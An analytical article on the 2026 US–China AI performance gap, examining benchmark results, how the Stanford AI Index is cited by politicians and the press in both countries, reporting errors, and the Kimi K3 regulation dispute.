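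All these measures compare models that outsiders can use. *GLM-5.3*, an August 2026 article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that this makes Chinese developers look better than they are. Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. If an American company releases a model four months after finishing it, and a Chinese company releases an equal one six months after the American release, the public lag is six months. But the Chinese company finished its model about ten months after the American one did. The newsletter's view that American companies have far better models in private is a judgement that isn't based on measurements.

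### The position in late 2026

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, gave China its strongest results so far. It ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on Arena's main text leaderboard, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It also became the first Chinese model to lead Arena's leaderboard for building web pages and interfaces. The Decoder gave its score there as 1,679, against 1,631 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If the usual formula applies to that leaderboard, voters should prefer Kimi K3 in about 57% of matches, a slightly bigger advantage than Claude Opus 4.6 had over its Chinese rival in March.

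On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 solved about 39%, while some American models solved nearly 90%. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third on an index that combines several tests, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed in August. KrASIA reported that it came second to Claude Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects, with an average rank of 4.50 against Claude's 2.88.

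Some analysts still gave the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 9% in May and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), an article in the state-run newspaper, put it at about 3%. These percentages can be compared with the Index's 2.7% only if they are based on the same tests and scale.

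American companies have since released stronger models. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on the Epoch Capabilities Index (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). Later that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag could grow to as much as nine months. Ahmed pointed to export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

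## How the numbers are used in politics and the press

People on both sides of the American argument over AI regulation cite the AI Index, and Chinese outlets cite it as evidence of China's strengths. Most cite only one or two of its comparisons. These uses are easy to document, but none of them shows that the Index changed a law or a decision. Many prominent claims about an AI race with China don't rely on it.

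### David Sacks and the optimism survey

In January 2026 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued at the World Economic Forum in Davos that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race. He cited Stanford research in which 83% of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with 39% of Americans (Bove, 2026, *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'*). He linked American pessimism to excessive regulation, and worried about a future with 1,200 different state AI laws.

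The survey was run by the polling company Ipsos, not Stanford. Ipsos has published its AI Monitor every year since 2022, and the AI Index reprints the results. Sacks's figures appeared in the Index's 2025 edition, so they most likely describe opinion in 2024. The 2026 edition has similar figures, 84% for China and 38% for the United States, which a Chinese technology site also credited to a Stanford survey in its headline (IT之家's *斯坦福调查显示：84%中国受访者对AI感到兴奋，美国比例仅为38%* (2026)). But those are the shares of people who said AI products excited them. Sacks's figures answer a different question, so comparing the two editions doesn't show a trend.

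The 2025 survey covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries, an average of about 770 per country. For a sample of that size, the margin of error on a national figure is no more than about 4 points. The makeup of the sample matters more. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys can overrepresent younger, more urban and more educated people in emerging economies, although it was writing about a different survey, on AI at work, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. If Ipsos also recruited its Chinese respondents online, its figure probably overstates enthusiasm in China as a whole.

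That bias can't explain the whole gap, however. If the survey reached only the more enthusiastic half of the Chinese population, and nobody in the other half thought AI more beneficial than harmful, the national figure would be 41.5%, still slightly above the American one.

The inference from optimism to regulation is weaker. The Chinese public is highly optimistic, yet *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes China's regulatory constraints as wider than America's. IT之家 relayed Bloomberg's view that the two publics differ mainly in whether they expect to share in AI's benefits and whether they think technology companies obey the government. If that is right, closer oversight might make Americans more optimistic.

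The data on American opinion in the 2026 edition offer some support to both sides. Asked about federal AI regulation, 41% of respondents said it would not go far enough and 27% said it would go too far. But only 31% of Americans, the lowest share in any country surveyed, trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, which fits Sacks's position better.

### Opposite lessons from one report

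In November 2024 Ray Perrault, the director of the Index's steering committee, said the gap between the United States and China "is actually widening", according to ABC News' *US ahead in AI innovation, easily surpassing China in Stanford's new ranking*. Five months later the 2025 edition reported near parity in test scores. Perrault was talking about investment, so both statements could be true.

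Press coverage of the 2025 edition mostly emphasized the narrowing gap between the two countries. The headline of Axios' *U.S.'s AI lead over China rapidly shrinking* (2025) concerned performance, although the article also reported the wide American lead in private investment. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reported the large American lead in notable models alongside a warning from Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies that China could catch up. The Independent's *China rapidly closing gap in race to human-level AI, report says* described a race to human-level AI, but the Index's country comparisons don't measure how close either country is to that goal.

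The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, has used the Index both to reassure and to alarm. Its list of findings from the 2025 edition highlighted American dominance in investment. A year later, AEI's *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* presented the narrowing performance gap alongside testimony about Chinese theft of American trade secrets. Both editions of the Index reported a narrow performance gap and a wide investment gap.

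Some commentators treat the American lead in investment as evidence for flexible rules. Brookings' *The global AI race* argues that AI research needs them, and cites the Global AI Vibrancy Tool's figures on private investment in 2023 as evidence that the United States leads. The lead is real, but the figures don't show that light regulation caused it. The United States also has much larger technology companies and deeper capital markets, and the comparison omits most Chinese state funding.

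Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is a prominent advocate of light regulation whose May 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee does not cite the AI Index in any of its 33 endnotes. In *Adam Thierer Testimony*, Thierer (2025) asked for a moratorium on state AI rules and credited the success of American technology companies to the permissive internet policies of the 1990s. He also counted over 1,000 AI-related bills introduced in under five months, though such large totals usually include many proposals that never become law.

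A month earlier, Thierer had cited China's success instead of America's lead. *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer* (Thierer, 2025), written for a hearing on DeepSeek, opens with a section headed "China Has Caught Up". Advocates can therefore use either a narrow gap or a wide one to argue for deregulation.

The same is true of export controls, the US restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. If Chinese models are close behind American ones, the controls may have failed, or they may have kept Chinese models from being ahead. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of how Chinese developers would have done with unrestricted access to chips, which test scores can't provide.

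Thierer said at the DeepSeek hearing that traditional containment would not work, according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s AI Rise Flagged as Risk as US Lacks a Federal Framework* (2025). R Street Institute's *US must boost AI funding to vie with China* quotes Thierer as conceding that the controls had some impact but "do not solve the underlying problem".

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, gave the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party a more detailed answer on April 16, 2026. *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (Chan, 2026) describes the controls as "partial solutions". They slowed Chinese developers in the near term by limiting their computing power, but the developers still trailed closely. Chan attributed this to more efficient models, smuggled chips, computing centres abroad and distillation, among other things. The controls also pushed China to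 make its own chips, which supplied 41% of its AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone held 90% or more of that market.

Chan's testimony includes a chart from the 2026 AI Index, which had come out three days earlier. But its main claim about performance, that Chinese models lag by several months or more, appears with a chart from Artificial Analysis. For public opinion, Chan cited an Ipsos poll directly and did not credit it to Stanford.

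Other official work on the competition relies on different evidence. Ngor Luong's *Two Loops* (2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concentrates on Chinese industry. Luong argues that freely available models let Chinese factories use AI cheaply and collect data that rivals lack. Running such models takes less computing power than training them, so Luong concludes that even successful controls on training may not stop China from gaining an advantage. Some citations of the Index in Congress are made only in passing. Turner Lee (2025), in testimony that September, listed the 2025 edition in a footnote next to an article about governments paying for their own AI systems.

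### Chinese coverage

*China leads in AI publications, patents* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, opened with China's lead in papers, citations, patents and industrial robots, then mentioned the narrowing performance gap. It later acknowledged that the United States produces more top models and higher-impact patents and spends more on AI, but gave no figures for these. It did not report that American private investment was 23 times China's, or that an American model still ranked first on Arena.

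A longer analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, *From Technology Race to Multidimensional Game* (2026), described the performance gap as having "essentially closed", but also gave figures for the American leads on Arena, in notable models and in private investment. It also reported the Index's estimate of spending by government guidance funds, which Xinhua omitted even though it makes China's investment look larger. In Fudan's interpretation, the United States leads in software and China leads in putting AI into machines. The analysis pointed out that China installed 54.4% of the world's new industrial robots.

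Fudan University also concluded, as American commentary on the Index rarely does, that outside regulators find it harder to judge what AI models can do because companies disclose less about them and tests are saturating. It proposed better testing as a practical subject for cooperation between China, the United States and Europe, because all three have this problem.

The business press was mixed as well. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) listed American leads in models and investment in its summary. Chinese journalists also sometimes put American strengths first. 刘's article on the Chinese state institute's own index began with the United States' much higher score. It also quoted one of the institute's researchers on Chinese weaknesses in original research and high-performance computing, and on the growing gap in venture capital.

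### Errors in reporting the 2026 edition

The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), published six days after the edition, combined figures from different years and measures. The article's main claim was that a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023 had "collapsed to 2.7%". Several of its other figures also need correcting:

| The Next Web's statement | What the figures describe |
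|---|---|
| A gap of 17.5 to 31.6 points in May 2023 | Gaps on MMLU and HumanEval at the end of 2023 |
| A gap of 2.7%, or under three percentage points, in 2026 | A 39-point Arena lead, divided by the lower score |
| China's model count doubled from 15 | 15 is from the 2025 edition and 30 from the 2026 edition, which reports fewer releases in 2025 than in 2024 |
| China produced 23.2% of AI publications | The share for 2023. The share for 2024 was 17.8% |
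| China filed 69.7% of AI patents | The share of patents granted in 2023. The share for 2024 was 74.2% |
| The report identifies the US power grid as a bottleneck | Rogelberg attributes this warning to Goldman Sachs |

The date of May 2023 probably comes from the Index's Arena comparison. Rogelberg reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 then had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000. A 300-point lead implies that the American model would win about 85% of votes, compared with about 56% for the 39-point lead of March 2026. The correct comparison still shows a large narrowing since 2023, but it doesn't support the article's closing statement that the gap is "shrinking", because the lead had grown since February 2025 according to the 2026 edition's figures.

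The errors don't consistently favour one country. The old figures overstate China's share of papers and understate its share of patents. To its credit, The Next Web includes the Index's warning that private investment probably understates Chinese spending. The correct paper and patent shares were available in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*.

Three sources reported the same finding about migration differently. The number of AI researchers moving to the United States fell by 89% between 2017 and the latest year. Fudan University reported that this included an 80% fall in the past year. The Next Web wrote that 80% of the decline happened in the past year, and Rogelberg wrote that the decline had accelerated by 80%. If 100 researchers arrived in 2017 and 11 in the latest year, the previous year's number would be 55 in Fudan's version and about 82 in The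 Next Web's, so the latest fall would be 44 researchers in the first case and about 71 in the second.

Other sites made similar mistakes. Product Impact Pod's *Stanford's AI Index Proves the US Can't Buy Its Way* (2026) repeated the misdated gap. It also credited the AI Index with a sentence about how export controls alone can't solve America's talent problems. Rogelberg had quoted that sentence from a different report, produced by the Hoover Institution and Stanford HAI in 2025. AlgeriaTech dated the benchmark gaps correctly but gave the Arena lead as 2.7 percentage points. Caixin Global's summary, labeled as AI-generated, presented China's 41 of the 100 most-cited papers as a lead, although the United States had 46.

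Even careful readers can confuse editions of the Index. Fudan's analysis gave worldwide investment in generative AI in 2025 as $33.9 billion, but Axios had reported that figure from the previous edition, where it was the total for 2024.

### Who benefits from talk of a race

Talk of an AI race long predates the finding of near parity. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies have promoted it to win contracts, subsidies and lighter regulation. The article, which draws on a forthcoming paper, offers several examples:

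- In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead.
- The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill to require safety tests for powerful models, would hand China the lead.
- OpenAI's submission on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal.
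- Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI won a $249 million defence contract in 2022.

Wang's ratio is the reverse of what the AI Index shows for private investment, though Wang may have meant government or military spending. Transformer doesn't mention the AI Index among the sources of the story that the two countries are in an AI race, and most of its examples didn't depend on statistics.

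There is strong evidence that companies used the argument when it suited them, but much weaker evidence that it decided any policy, since officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Anthropic called for tighter export controls and Nvidia opposed them, yet each presented its position as the way to win. Companies have growing access to lawmakers. Stanford HAI counted 102 witnesses on AI before Congress in 2025, up from five in 2017, and 37% of the 2025 witnesses came from industry, though they didn't necessarily talk about China.

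Transformer also has a possible conflict of interest, which it discloses. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links to Anthropic and supported several organisations that the article credits with shaping the Biden administration's China policy.

A warning can be true even when a company profits from it. Chan told Congress that China's military and security agencies have long sought AI for offensive and defensive uses. The testimony that AEI quoted went further, alleging that Iran had recently attacked American forces with weapons that used Chinese AI. The US-China Commission's paper predicts that the contest will shape the balance of power for decades. Transformer itself accepts that some people who talk about a race have legitimate concerns.

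The two sides disagree mostly about what kind of competition it is. Many American advocates describe a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, in which the first country to get there gains a lasting advantage. Transformer replies that China's main AI plan doesn't mention AGI and that the Chinese government has not pooled the country's computing power for such a project. Chan also sees several contests instead of one, and says Chinese policymakers are more interested in efficiency, adoption and robotics. Chan still supports restrictions on the most advanced chips.

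Which of the Index's numbers matter most depends on what the two countries are competing over. In a race to AGI, the performance of the best models and the money behind them would matter most, and the United States leads on both. If the competition is over using AI throughout the economy, industrial robot installations might be more informative than a small lead on Arena. China installed roughly 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with 34,200 in the United States.

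### The dispute over Kimi K3

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Sacks again warned that regulation could lose the United States the AI race, this time citing Arena's leaderboard for web interfaces, where the Chinese model had taken first place. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* reported that Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the result "concerning". He blamed American bans on new data centres and a push for federal approval of models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests.

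The ranking was accurate, but it covered one kind of task, and Kimi K3 did much worse against the best American models in mathematics and cybersecurity.

In *An open letter to David Sacks*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, accepted that China was catching up but argued that excessive regulation was not the cause. The timing supports this. Chinese models made most of their gains on American ones in 2023 and 2024, and in April 2025 witnesses before Congress were still complaining that the United States had no federal framework for AI. Sacks could answer that the warning was about future rules, which might slow American companies even if earlier ones had not. Kimi K3's ranking can't settle that, since it doesn't measure how much a safety test would delay a release.

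Axios also pointed out that Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights, which would let anyone run it, and that American regulators can't control such a release. That supports Sacks's complaint that American rules would bind only one side, but it also means that deregulating American companies would not remove any danger from the Chinese model. Marcus suggested that the United States at least consider working with China on AI for the global good instead of starting a new cold war.
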